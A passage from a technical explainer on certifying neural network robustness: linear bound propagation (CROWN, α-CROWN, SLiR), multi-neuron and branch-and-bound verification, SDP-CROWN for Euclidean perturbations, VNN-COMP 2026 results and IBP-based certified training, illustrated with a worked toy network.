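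If we instead carry separate upper and lower linear bounds forward, again with lower slopes of 0, the result is −6, no better than IBP. Before it reaches the margin, the calculation replaces h1 with its upper line in the bound for p and its lower line in the bound for q, so the two h1 terms can no longer cancel. Back-substitution combines these terms first, so it needs only one line for h1.

### Optimising the lower slopes

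CROWN's usual rule for ReLUs sets the lower slope to 1 if u is larger than |l| and to 0 otherwise. This minimises the area between the two lines. But a small area for one unit doesn't guarantee a good bound on the margin. In the example with two hidden layers, z2 lies in [−10, 18], so the rule selects a slope of 1 for h2:

| Lower slope for h2 | Lower bound on the margin |
|---|---|
| 1 (smallest area) | −16 |
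| 0 | 8 |
| 7/88, about 0.08 (best possible) | 9.3 |
| (true minimum) | 17 |

*Beta-CROWN* notes that CROWN and DeepPoly are fast but loose, and that more running time doesn't improve them. α-CROWN, which *Fast and Complete* (2020) introduced, uses extra time to adjust the slopes. It computes the bound, finds how it changes with each slope, moves the slopes in the direction that raises the bound, and repeats. In the example, the slope would start at 1 and move down towards 7/88. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a sound bound, so the certificate is valid whenever the search stops.

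The best slope depends on the quantity being bounded, so it can differ between rival classes. Slopes also affect the intervals at intermediate layers, and tighter intervals there give tighter bounding lines in later layers.

Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*, tested this optimisation by running α-CROWN on two digit classifiers with layers of 500 units, one with sigmoid activations and one with tanh. For these activations, the upper lines are adjustable too. On 100 images with ε = 8/255, 20 optimisation steps for each bound raised the number of certified images from 27 to 33 for the sigmoid network and from 10 to 20 for the tanh network. The total time rose from 16 to 3,185 seconds for the sigmoid network and from 19 to 3,579 seconds for the tanh network, about 200 times as long in both cases.

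α-CROWN is also the starting point of α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the annual verification competition from 2021 to 2025. According to *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026), α,β-CROWN first tries α-CROWN and splits the problem into cases only if the bounds are not tight enough.

### Combining boxes with linear bounds

All of these methods need an interval for a ReLU's input before they can draw the lines for that ReLU. CROWN computes these intervals by back-substitution too, so a network with 10,000 hidden units and ten classes needs bounds for thousands of hidden values as well as for the nine margins. According to Kern and colleagues, the running time is on the order of the square of the number of layers, because each layer requires its own pass back to the input.

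*Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019) introduces CROWN-IBP, a combination that takes less computation. It computes all the hidden intervals with IBP and uses back-substitution only for the margins. With nine margins, the backward part takes roughly as much computation as nine ordinary backward passes. This makes it practical to recompute the bound at every training step, as CROWN-IBP was designed to do.

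The reduced computation comes with looser lines. The vertical distance between DeepZ's two parallel lines is −lu/(u − l), which is 1 for the interval [−2, 2] and 10 for [−20, 20]. Wider intervals also make more ReLUs unstable. In the toy network, CROWN-IBP and CROWN certify the same radius of 1/3, because IBP's intervals for the first layer are exact. In a deep network, IBP's intervals can be so wide that the lines drawn from them recover little.

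Tang (2022), in *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods*, placed these methods in one scheme called IBP-Lin. For each layer, a number specifies how many layers the back-substitution goes back:

| Back-substitution in IBP-Lin | Resulting method |
|---|---|
| none at any layer | IBP |
| from the last layer to the input, none elsewhere | CROWN-IBP |
| from every layer to the input | CROWN or Fast-Lin |

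Between these cases, back-substitution can stop partway and take the minimum over the box at some hidden layer.

Tang proved that carrying back-substitution further back can loosen the bound by any amount, and notes that earlier work appears to assume it always tightens the bound. The proof uses parallel lines and intervals from IBP. A small network shows the same effect. It computes h = ReLU(x) for x in [−1, 1], then applies three layers that each multiply by 10 and apply a ReLU. IBP gives the exact lower bound of 0 on the output. Parallel lines give h a lower line of x/2, which is −1/2 at x = −1. All later ReLUs are stable, so the three layers multiply this value by 1000 and the output bound is −500. If back-substitution stops at the box [0, 1] for h, the bound is 0 again.

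The example with two hidden layers has the same problem. CROWN's rule gives a bound of −16, while IBP gives −6. In the toy network, affine arithmetic gives an upper bound of 1 + ε on the margin, although the hidden units are never negative and the margin can't exceed 1.

Using a lower slope of 0 for every unstable ReLU avoids this problem. On the interval [l, u], the ReLU's upper and lower lines then stay between 0 and u, which are the bounds IBP uses. So if back-substitution starts from IBP's hidden intervals, its bound can't be looser than IBP's.

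However, a lower slope of 0 can loosen the bound. For z in [−1, 9], the minimum of ReLU(z) − z is 0. A lower slope of 1 gives exactly this bound, while a slope of 0 gives −9.

The simplest fix is to compute both intervals and keep their intersection. If both intervals are sound, the value lies in each of them, so the larger lower end and the smaller upper end are both valid bounds. IBP-Lin does this at every layer where it uses back-substitution. For the toy network's margin, intersecting [1 − 3ε, 1 + ε] and [1 − 4ε, 1] gives [1 − 3ε, 1], which is 3ε wide, compared with 4ε for each original interval. IBP takes so little computation that the extra interval adds almost nothing to the total.

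### Getting a radius from a failed proof

An IBP run that fails gives no certificate of any size, but a linear bound can still yield a smaller certificate. If we test the toy network at ε = 0.4, back-substitution gives

margin ≥ 1 − x1 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2 − x1

The minimum over the box is −0.2, so the proof fails at ε = 0.4. But the inequality holds everywhere in the box, and its right-hand side is positive whenever x1 is below 0.2. The same calculation therefore certifies a radius of 0.2.

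In *Training Provably Robust Models by Polyhedral Envelope Regularization*, Liu, Salzmann and Süsstrunk (2019) turned this into a general rule. For each rival class, the linear bound equals zero on a flat surface in the input space. If d is the distance from the input to the nearest of these surfaces, the certified radius is the smaller of ε and d. For box-shaped perturbations, the distance to a surface is the linear bound's value at the input divided by the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients.

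In the toy network, d = 1 − 2ε for any tested ε up to 1/2. The certificate can't extend beyond the tested box. A larger ε expands that box but loosens the lines, which moves the surface closer to the input. The certified radius is largest, at 1/3, when ε = 1 − 2ε.

This rule finds the same largest certified radius in fewer runs. After the failed run at 0.4, ordinary bisection establishes only that the certified radius is below 0.4, while Liu and colleagues' rule also establishes that it is at least 0.2.

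### Activations other than ReLU

Many current networks use smooth activations such as GELU or Swish (also called SiLU), for which good bounding lines are harder to find. α-CROWN uses hand-written rules for some activations and breaks others into simpler operations. For example, it splits Mish, x·tanh(ln(1 + eˣ)), into several steps, which loosens the bounds and in effect makes the network deeper.

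Kern and colleagues' method, SLiR, works for general activations and keeps each function whole. It chooses a slope m and then shifts the line up just far enough to cover the function f on the interval:

offset = the maximum of f(z) − mz over [l, u]

For a ReLU on [−2ε, 2ε] and a slope of 1/2, the offset is ε, which reproduces the upper line z/2 + ε. SLiR finds the offset of a lower line in the same way, but takes the minimum. Every slope gives a sound line, so SLiR can optimise the slopes as α-CROWN does.

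For some functions, such as sigmoid and tanh, a formula gives the points where the maximum can occur. For others, SLiR encloses the function once between two chains of straight segments, then uses those segments to find the offsets at every later step. This requires only a limit on how steep the function can be. SLiR also restricts the slopes to a range, because for any slope outside it, another line would always be better.

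Kern and colleagues tested both methods on four-layer convolutional networks for handwritten digits, again with 100 images and ε = 8/255. The second column below gives an upper bound on the number of images that can be certified, because it counts the images for which a PGD attack found no adversarial example.

| Activation | No attack found | α-CROWN before optimisation | α-CROWN after | SLiR before optimisation | SLiR after |
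|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GELU | 92 | 64 | 70 | 72 | 75 |
| Swish | 86 | 34 | 47 | 76 | 76 |
| Mish | 92 | 0 | 6 | 63 | 66 |
| LiSHT, x·tanh(x) | 95 | 0 | 9 | 81 | 86 |

For LiSHT, SLiR certified 86 images, 7.8 times as many as the 11 certified by the best earlier method in the comparison. The gain is much smaller for GELU, where α-CROWN already has a hand-written rule. For Swish, optimising the slopes did not raise SLiR's count.

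SLiR takes longer to set up than α-CROWN. For the GELU network, SLiR needed 647 seconds before optimisation, while α-CROWN needed 7. Including optimisation, SLiR took 5,794 seconds and α-CROWN took 3,488. For Mish, SLiR was faster, taking 6,213 seconds compared with 16,172 for α-CROWN.

On CIFAR-10, even at ε = 1/255, both methods certified fewer than half of the images that withstood the PGD attack. For GELU, 60 images withstood it, of which SLiR certified 21 and α-CROWN 14. For LiSHT, 56 did, and neither method certified any of them. Since PGD can miss adversarial examples, these differences don't directly measure how loose the linear bounds are.

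## What closes the rest of the gap?

Linear bounds certify the toy network up to a radius of 1/3, short of the true 1/2, and better lines can't close this gap. Verifiers can certify larger radii by bounding several ReLUs together, splitting the problem into cases, or discarding parts of the input box that they have already proved safe.

### The single-neuron barrier

Even the triangle relaxation, the tightest convex enclosure of a single ReLU, includes points the network never reaches. In the toy network, the input (ε, 0) gives both ReLUs an input of ε, so both hidden units equal ε. The triangles also allow h1 = h2 = 1.5ε there, which makes the sum 3ε. So no method that encloses each ReLU separately over its own input interval can certify this network beyond ε = 1/3.

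*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) measured how much this ceiling mattered in trained networks. It showed that the ceiling applied to DeepZ, Fast-Lin, CROWN and DeepPoly, and also to verifiers that solve the dual problem, a related optimisation in which every candidate solution gives a valid bound.

They then computed the ceiling layer by layer, solving linear programs to find the tightest interval that the triangles allow for each hidden unit. Finally, they solved one more program for each rival class. The experiments took more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster of 1,000 processor nodes.

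The table gives their results for a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 100 units. Each percentage is a bound on the robust error, the share of test images that the network gets wrong after some permitted change.

| Training | ε | Lower bound from PGD | Range from exact solver | Upper bound from best single-neuron relaxation | Upper bound from fast linear method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
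| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.4% | 20.4–48.7% | 65.7% | 75.9% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 0.1 | 15.9% | 16.3–34.4% | 61.6% | 71.3% |
| Certified, with linear bounds | 0.1 | 13.4% | 14.5% | 17.2% | 18.3% |

The exact solver had an hour per image and timed out on some, so it gave only a range for the true error. For the adversarially trained network, the true error was at most 34.4%, but the best single-neuron relaxation gave an upper bound of 61.6%. The relaxation therefore caused much of the gap, and its extra computation improved on the fast method's bound by only about ten points.

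Salman and colleagues also compared radii, using ten images from each dataset. For digit networks with ordinary or adversarial training, the certified radius was 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the radius at which PGD succeeded. For CIFAR-10 networks it was 1.5 to 2 times smaller. Some of that difference may come from PGD missing closer adversarial examples.

The ceiling applies to methods that bound each ReLU using only the sum entering it. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) also treats one ReLU at a time but uses the separate inputs that make up the sum. In the toy network, h1 is either 0 or x1 + x2, and both are at most x2 + ε. By the same reasoning, h2 is at most ε − x2. Adding these bounds cancels x2 and gives h1 + h2 ≤ 2ε, which certifies the true radius of 1/2. In deeper layers, the inputs to a ReLU are hidden values, and a box around them again ignores how they depend on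 each other.

### Bounding several ReLUs together

For the toy network, a useful multi-neuron constraint is

h1 + h2 ≤ x1 + ε

The left side is 0, x1 + x2, x1 − x2 or 2·x1, depending on which units are on, and none of these exceeds x1 + ε inside the input box. Since x1 is at most ε, the left side is at most 2ε, so this constraint also certifies 1/2.

The constraint holds only because the ReLU inputs z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2 lie in a diamond. In terms of these inputs, it is h1 + h2 ≤ (z1 + z2)/2 + ε. It fails at the corner (2ε, 2ε) of the IBP box, where the left side is 4ε and the right side is 3ε. If we know only that z1 and z2 lie in a box, the tightest joint enclosure of the two ReLUs is just the two triangles, so treating the ReLUs together gains nothing. A multi-neuron method therefore has to keep some relation between the inputs, such as |z1| + |z2| ≤ 2ε.

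Inequalities like this can also serve as cutting planes, which hold for every point the real network can reach but exclude some points that the relaxation allows. This one excludes the point with x = (ε, 0) and h1 = h2 = 1.5ε. The verifier α,β-CROWN uses two cutting-plane methods, GCP-CROWN and BICCOS. BICCOS derives its cuts from the results of branch and bound.

The difficulty is choosing which ReLUs to combine, since 1,000 unstable ReLUs form 499,500 pairs. In *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, Shmuel and Katz (2026) start with single-neuron bounds and, if these are inconclusive, add joint constraints for a small set of ReLUs. They choose the set using the scoring rules that other verifiers use to decide which ReLU to split, because those rules are already meant to find ReLUs whose single-neuron bounds are too loose.

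Shmuel and Katz added this to the verifier Marabou and tested it on fully connected digit classifiers. The modified verifier solved 49% more problems than Marabou alone and reduced the running time by 17%. These figures compare versions of Marabou, so they don't show how the method would perform in a faster verifier.

### Splitting ReLUs

Branch and bound removes the relaxation error of a ReLU by splitting it into two cases, on and off. The verifier bounds each case, discards those it can prove safe, and splits the rest again.

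In the toy network, splitting only h1 doesn't help:

- If z1 ≤ 0, then h1 = 0 and the upper line for h2 gives a sum of at most 2ε.
- If z1 ≥ 0, then h1 = x1 + x2. With the upper line for h2, the bound on the sum is 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + ε, which reaches 3ε at (ε, ε).

The proof needs both cases, so the certified radius stays at 1/3. Splitting h2 as well makes the sum an exact linear expression in each case, and its maximum is 2ε. This certifies every radius below 1/2. The proof takes only three cases, because the case with z1 ≤ 0 needs no second split.

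Exact solvers based on mixed-integer programming do the same thing with an extra variable a for each unstable ReLU, where a is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. For an input z in [l, u], the constraints are:

- h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z
- h ≤ u·a
- h ≤ z − l(1 − a)

The constraints force h = z when a = 1 and h = 0 when a = 0. If a can take any value between 0 and 1, they describe exactly the triangle relaxation. The solver starts from that relaxation and splits on the variables a. α,β-CROWN also uses this formulation for smaller networks and takes the hidden intervals from α-CROWN.

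For larger networks, solving a linear program in every case takes too long, so verifiers use fast linear bounds. These bounds need a way to use the new information from a split, and β-CROWN provides one. Suppose the linear bound on a margin is 2x1 + x2, with both inputs between −1 and 1, and the current case requires x1 + x2 ≥ 1. If we ignore the requirement, the minimum is −3. But x1 + x2 − 1 is never negative in this case, so we can subtract any non-negative multiple β of it and still have a valid lower bound. With β = 2, the result is

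2x1 + x2 − 2(x1 + x2 − 1) = 2 − x2 ≥ 1

This is the exact minimum for this case. Every β ≥ 0 gives a sound bound, so the verifier can adjust the multipliers along with the slopes and stop at any time. For splits in deeper layers, β-CROWN adds the corresponding terms during back-substitution. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2022), in *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound*, save time by starting each case with the multipliers of the case it was split from.

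### Splitting the input box

Another option is to cut the input box into smaller boxes and certify each one. This works even with plain IBP. If we cut the range of x2 into k equal slices centred at c, each slice has a half-width of ε/k. The upper end for h1 is then ε + c + ε/k, and for h2 it is ε − c + ε/k. The centre cancels, so in every slice

h1 + h2 ≤ 2ε(1 + 1/k)

| Slices of x2 | IBP bound on h1 + h2 | Certified radius |
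|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4ε | 0.25 |
| 2 | 3ε | 0.333 |
| 4 | 2.5ε | 0.4 |
| 10 | 2.2ε | 0.455 |
| 100 | 2.02ε | 0.495 |

Two slices of x2 are enough for IBP to match the linear bounds. Slicing x1 instead doesn't help, however many slices we make, because both hidden units still have an upper bound of 2ε in the slice that contains x1 = ε. Slicing x2 helps because x2 is the input whose effects cancel in the real network but not in IBP.

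The best direction to split depends on the bounding method. With linear bounds, splitting either input's interval in half lowers the bound on the sum to 8ε/3 and raises the certified radius to 3/8.

Input splitting suits networks with few inputs. Halving each input's range once gives 32 boxes for a network with five inputs, but 2^3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image. The verifier PyRAT therefore splits inputs for small problems and ReLUs for larger networks.

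Even with two inputs, cuts parallel to the axes can fail to close the gap. *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification* (Hjort and Rezine, 2026) shows this with max(x, y), computed as x + ReLU(y − x) for inputs between 0 and 1. Linear bounds give an upper bound of 3/2, but the true maximum is 1. If we repeatedly halve the range of x, each time splitting the half nearer 1, the last box still contains points on both sides of the line x = y after any number of cuts, so the ReLU remains unstable and the upper bound stays above 1.

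Hjort and Rezine instead cut along the line x = y, which makes the ReLU stable on each side. Their bounding method needs a box, so they rotate the coordinates to make one axis perpendicular to the cut. The rotated box is larger than the region it encloses, and the first bound is still 3/2. But the calculation also shows that the ReLU is on in that region. With this fact, the output in the original coordinates is y, which is at most 1.

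In deeper layers, the input to a ReLU has separate lower and upper linear bounds, so a cut can leave a third region in which the unit is still unstable. On collision-avoidance networks with five inputs, Hjort and Rezine's tool needed up to two orders of magnitude fewer splits than ReluVal, an established verifier that cuts parallel to the axes. They did not set out to compare their tool with verifiers that split ReLUs.

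### Clipping away what is already proved

After a split, the intervals for the hidden units could shrink, which would give better lines in later layers. Verifiers usually don't recompute these intervals because there are so many. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 units. Recomputing all its bounds can take 10 seconds for each case, and a search may involve thousands of cases.

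They avoid this by saving the linear bounds for the hidden units and changing only the input region over which they evaluate them. This takes 0.3 seconds in the same example. They use the split constraints or a failed proof to shrink the region.

The toy network's failed proof at ε = 0.4 left a lower bound of 0.2 − x1 on the margin. Any counterexample must therefore have x1 ≥ 0.2, so we can discard the rest of the box. With x1 in [0.2, 0.4], both ReLU inputs lie in [−0.2, 0.8] instead of [−0.8, 0.8]. The upper lines become 0.8z + 0.16, and

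margin ≥ 0.68 − 1.6·x1 ≥ 0.04

The proof now succeeds at ε = 0.4 without splitting. At ε = 0.45, it takes two rounds of clipping. For this network, enough rounds will certify any radius below 1/2.

Zhou and colleagues call this version relaxed clipping, because it replaces the remaining region with the smallest box around it. Their complete clipping keeps the exact constraint. In the earlier example with inputs between −1 and 1 and x1 + x2 ≥ 1, relaxed clipping shrinks both ranges to [0, 1] and raises the lower bound on 2x1 + x2 from −3 to 0. Complete clipping finds the best multiplier β, which gives the exact minimum, 1. With one constraint, the best β is always either 0 or a value at which an input's coefficient becomes zero (here 1 and 2), so sorting these values is enough to find it.

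When there are several constraints, complete clipping adjusts one multiplier at a time. One round took 0.0028 seconds on a graphics processor, while a standard linear programming solver limited to ten iterations took 2.47 seconds, about 880 times as long, for similar accuracy. In some cases, clipping reduced the number of subproblems in branch and bound by 96%. Zhou and colleagues have built clipping into α,β-CROWN.

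### Choosing which ReLU to split

A poor choice of ReLU doubles the number of cases without tightening the bound. One common rule, FSB, first estimates how much each split would improve a simple linear bound and then runs a more accurate calculation on the promising candidates. This takes many extra bound computations per split. De Palma and colleagues proposed a faster score called UPB, which multiplies two numbers that the verifier already has:

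- the height of the ReLU's upper line at z = 0, which is −lu/(u − l)
- the weight that the line receives in the current bound

Computing the scores for all ReLUs takes about as long as one backward pass through the network, and the verifier performed about as well with them as with FSB.

In *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, Li, Song and Li (2026) examine the point where the proof failed, which is the input that minimizes the linear bound on the margin. This input is a corner of the input box, and the signs of the bound's coefficients show which one. If the real network misclassifies it, the search is over. If not, they check which ReLUs have lines far from their true values at that point.

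For the toy network, the bound is 1 − 2ε − x1, which is smallest at x1 = ε. Their rule sets x2 to −ε when its coefficient is zero. At (ε, −ε), the line for h2 is exact, but the line for h1 is too high by ε, so h1 is the unit to split. In the case z1 ≥ 0, the minimum moves to (ε, ε). There the line for h2 is too high by ε, so h2 is the second unit to split.

Li and colleagues give an example in which ranking ReLUs by interval width picks the wrong one to split. One ReLU has an input in [−2, 18] and another in [−4, 4], with equal weights. At the failure point, their inputs are 8 and 0. The line for the wide one is too high by 1 and the line for the narrow one by 2, so splitting the narrow one removes more error. UPB would also choose the narrow one, since it scores the wide one at 1.8 and the narrow one at 2. The example therefore counts against ranking by width, but it doesn't show that locating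 the failure point is necessary. They do report smaller search trees and shorter running times than with established rules on digit and CIFAR-10 networks.

### How far current verifiers get

The annual VNN-COMP competition runs verifiers on the same problems with equal-cost hardware. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that α,β-CROWN won again in July 2026, settling 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. Vibecheck, which its developers created in two months using the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108. It combines zonotopes, slope optimisation, mixed-integer programming and branch and bound.

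One entry, SuperSimple, shows what is possible without branching. It runs a PGD attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and returns no verdict if none of them settles the problem.

| Verifier | Counterexamples found | Properties proved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,182 | 1,982 | 3,164 |
| SuperSimple | 1,007 | 544 | 1,551 |

SuperSimple found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs. This difference overstates the value of branching because SuperSimple obtained results on fewer benchmarks, and the organisers of several image benchmarks had removed the problems that CROWN could solve. On a malware classification benchmark that was not filtered this way, SuperSimple solved 149 of 150 problems and α,β-CROWN solved all 150.

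An early-stage verifier called Agate used plain IBP with input splitting. A bug invalidated its counterexamples and left it with a score of zero, but its proofs are still informative. On the collision-avoidance networks, which have five inputs, Agate proved 85 properties, compared with 54 for SuperSimple and 139 for the best verifiers. On a text benchmark with 30 inputs, it proved 162, compared with 161 for SuperSimple and 418 for the best verifiers. It proved only seven on all the other benchmarks together.

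Three verifiers solved all 186 collision-avoidance problems, with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. The original runs on these problems took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

Image classifiers remain harder, even after certified training. Before the competition, Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on six such networks, with 10,000 test images each and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. It timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 images. The timeout rate was 1.3% for two CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 8/255, but 6.6% and 14.3% for two at ε = 2/255.

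These timeouts can affect which network looks better. At 2/255, the standard network has a certified accuracy of 66.0% and a wider one has 60.3%. If every unresolved image were robust, the wider network would be ahead, with 74.6% against 72.6%. Kaulen chose 60 problems from the six networks for the competition, deliberately including many hard ones. α,β-CROWN solved 38, more than any other verifier.

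### Tighter shapes for Euclidean perturbations

When a Euclidean ball limits the change to the input, boxes between the layers can loosen the bounds by up to a factor of √n. SDP-CROWN, a 2025 method, reduces this looseness by also enclosing the ReLU inputs in an ellipsoid whose axes line up with the coordinates. It then finds linear bounds that need to hold only where the ellipsoid and the box overlap. SDP stands for semidefinite programming, a type of optimisation that can handle constraints on sums of squares.

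In the toy network, a disc of radius ρ around the input becomes a disc of radius √2·ρ after the first layer. The box around it gives linear upper bounds that add up to x1 + √2·ρ, which certifies a radius of about 0.414. Over the disc itself, the offset falls to ρ:

h1 + h2 ≤ x1 + ρ ≤ 2ρ

This certifies the true Euclidean radius of 1/2. It is the same joint constraint as before, with ρ in place of ε.

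SDP-CROWN works less well when a layer stretches the disc into a narrow, tilted ellipse. For example, a layer with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) turns a disc of radius 1 into an ellipse with half-axes of 3 and 1, tilted by 45 degrees. SDP-CROWN encloses this ellipse in a disc of radius 3, which is three times too wide in the narrow direction. This looseness is small for networks whose training limits how much each layer can stretch distances, but it can be large for others.

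In November 2026, Chiu and colleagues introduced affine-image SDP-CROWN, which keeps the tilted ellipse. It describes the ReLU inputs as all points Wx + b for x in the previous ellipsoid, so the description is exact for the first layer. In later layers, the matrix multiplication adds no error, but any error from earlier layers carries forward. The method also adjusts the slopes of the linear bounds to fit this smaller region, whereas the original SDP-CROWN takes them from the family that α-CROWN uses.

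Using the ellipse exactly would require solving a large semidefinite program for each layer to find a number σ at least as large as every eigenvalue of a certain matrix. Chiu and colleagues replace this with a simpler condition that is sufficient but sometimes stricter. For each row, they add the diagonal entry to the absolute values of the other entries, and σ must be at least the largest total. In the example, the matrix WᵀW has rows (5, 4) and (4, 5), so the condition gives σ ≥ 9, and 9 is also the largest eigenvalue. Adjustable weights on the entries make the condition less strict in other cases. In convolutional layers, most entries are zero because two pixels interact only if the same filter window covers both.

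The table shows the percentage of images the method verified on five networks trained without limits on stretching. Accuracy under a PGD attack is an upper bound on that percentage.

| Network and Euclidean radius | Accuracy under attack | Best earlier verifier | Affine-image SDP-CROWN | With branch and bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, ordinary training, 0.15 | 98 | 42 | 69 | 86.5 |
| Digits, adversarial training, 0.25 | 98.5 | 33 | 90.5 | 96.5 |
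| CIFAR-10, ordinary training, 8/255 | 75.5 | 34.5 | 51.5 | 61.5 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training (first network), 32/255 | 63.5 | 13.5 | 39.5 | 49 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training (second network), 32/255 | 53 | 14.5 | 37.5 | 42 |

The new method gained 17 to 57.5 percentage points over the best earlier verifier, or 27 to 63.5 with branch and bound. Even without branching, it verified more images than β-CROWN and BICCOS did with branching. It took 4 to 25 seconds per image on average, while they took more than 100. On networks whose training did limit stretching, it improved on the original SDP-CROWN by only 2 to 11.5 points.

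Chiu and colleagues applied the tilted ellipse only at the first layer of the five networks in the table. On the CIFAR-10 networks, verified accuracy is still 11 to 14.5 percentage points lower than accuracy under attack.

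## Can a network be trained so that its boxes are tight?

Certified training changes a network's weights so that even plain IBP gives useful bounds, whereas verifiers leave the weights fixed and use more computation to calculate the bounds.

In the toy network, all of the looseness depends on the size of the hidden units' weights on x2. Let h1 = ReLU(x1 + a·x2) and h2 = ReLU(x1 − a·x2), so that a = 1 gives the original network. At (0, 0), the true radius is 1/2 for every a between 0 and 1. The IBP lower bound on the margin is 1 − 2(1 + a)ε, which certifies a radius of 1/(2 + 2a). Lowering a from 1 to 0 raises the certified radius from 1/4 to the true value of 1/2.

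The margin at (0, 0) is 1 for every value of a, so ordinary training doesn't push a down. IBP training does, because its loss includes the bound, which depends on a.

### A loss computed from the output box

Training changes the weights in small steps that reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong the scores are. Gowal and colleagues used a loss with two terms. The clean term is the ordinary loss for the unaltered image. The worst-case term applies the same formula to the worst-case scores, which are the lower end of the interval for the correct class and the upper end for every other class.

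Suppose the correct class has the interval [2, 5] and its two rivals have [1, 3] and [0, 1]. The worst-case scores are then 2, 3 and 1, and the worst-case margins are −1 and 1. The usual loss for classifiers, cross-entropy, is

loss = ln(1 + e^(−m₁) + e^(−m₂) + …)

where m₁, m₂ and so on are the margins. Here it comes to 1.41. If the unaltered image scores 3.5, 2 and 0.5, its own loss is only 0.24. No single input has to produce all the worst-case scores, so the worst-case loss is an upper limit on the loss of any permitted input.

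The full loss is a weighted average:

total loss = κ × clean loss + (1 − κ) × worst-case loss

With κ = 1, this is ordinary training. The IBP rules use only sums, products, absolute values and activation functions, so a program can compute how the worst-case loss changes with each weight, just as it does for the clean loss.

For the toy network at ε = 0.25, the clean loss is always 0.31, while the worst-case loss falls with a:

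| a | Lower bound on the margin | Worst-case loss | Certified radius | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.333 | 0.67 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.5 | 1 |

Merging the last layer with the margins also helps in training. For a small network on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, it lowered the median verified error at ε = 0.4 by 0.7 to 3.9 percentage points, depending on the loss function. Verified error is 100% minus certified accuracy.

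IBP training is also fast. One pass through the training images took 1.5 seconds for that network with ordinary training and 3.5 seconds with IBP. Adversarial training with seven PGD steps took 8.5 seconds, and an earlier certified method based on linear relaxations took two minutes.

### Why ε has to grow slowly

Gowal and colleagues found that training at the full ε from the start fails. On MNIST at ε = 0.4, no network trained this way got more than 11.35% of the images right. That is exactly the share of test images that show a 1, so these networks may have given the same answer to every image.

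The boxes of a randomly initialised network are too wide to provide useful guidance. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, calculated how much the average width grows at each layer. For a layer with n inputs per unit, the factor is

(n/2) × average absolute weight

The 1/2 appears because the ReLUs cut off half the width on average. With Xavier initialisation, a common default for random starting weights, the factor is √n/4. One layer in the experiments had n = 32,768 inputs per unit, so it made the boxes 45 times as wide.

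When the worst-case loss is this large, the easiest way to reduce it is for the network to ignore its input. A network that gives all ten classes the same score for every image has boxes of zero width and a loss of ln 10, about 2.3. By comparison, a worst-case margin of −45 against just one rival class gives a loss of at least 45.

Gowal and colleagues therefore begin with ordinary training, then raise ε gradually from 0 to its target while lowering κ from 1 to either 1/2 or 0, whichever gives the better result. At ε = 0 the two terms of the loss are equal. As ε rises, the boxes widen slowly, and training can limit their width while the network continues to classify the images. For CIFAR-10, they trained for 3,200 epochs, with 5,000 steps of ordinary training, 50,000 steps of rising ε, and 45,000 steps at the final value. The final ε was 10% larger than the radius they wanted to certify.

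### What the 2018 networks achieved

The table compares Gowal and colleagues' networks with the best results they cited from earlier work. They checked their own networks with an exact solver, limited to ten minutes per image.

| Dataset and ε | Earlier verified error | Verified error with IBP training | Error on unaltered images with IBP training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 3.67% | 2.23% | 1.06% |
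| MNIST, 0.3 | 19.32% | 8.05% | 1.66% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 46.11% | 49.98% | 29.84% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 78.22% | 67.96% | 50.51% |

The earlier figure for MNIST at 0.3 comes from a method that penalises unstable ReLUs, and the other three come from training on linear relaxations. At 2/255, training on linear relaxations still gave better results.

The improvement at 8/255 does not appear to come from better verification. The earlier method's 78.22% was computed without an exact solver, but when Gowal and colleagues retrained that method on their own networks and applied the exact solver, the error was 79.21%. A third method had already reached 73.33% at a slightly smaller radius of 7.65/255, so the gain over all previous work was smaller than the table shows.

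They also trained a network on ImageNet pictures reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, with 1,000 classes. At ε = 1/255, IBP alone gave a verified error of 93.87%, compared with 99.9% for random guessing. The network misclassified 84% of the unaltered pictures, while one with ordinary training misclassified 49%.

### Shortening the schedule

Shi and colleagues reduced the 3,200 epochs for CIFAR-10 to 160, of which 80 have a rising ε. They made three changes.

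The first is a new initialisation, which draws each weight from a normal distribution with standard deviation √(2π)/n. This makes the growth factor exactly 1, which keeps the boxes small but leaves τ unchanged.

The second change is to apply batch normalisation after every layer, which earlier networks had done for only some layers or none. Batch normalisation shifts and rescales a layer's values to keep their average and spread stable. IBP training tends to switch ReLUs off, because a ReLU that is off for every permitted input has the output interval [0, 0], which is as narrow as possible. If too many are off, the network cannot classify well. Normalisation moves the centres of the intervals back towards zero, so more ReLUs stay in use.

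Finally, they add two penalties while ε is rising. One applies when a layer's boxes are on average much wider than the input box. The other applies when the always-on and always-off units have very unequal effects on the layer's mean or variance. Both penalties fade to zero as ε reaches its target.

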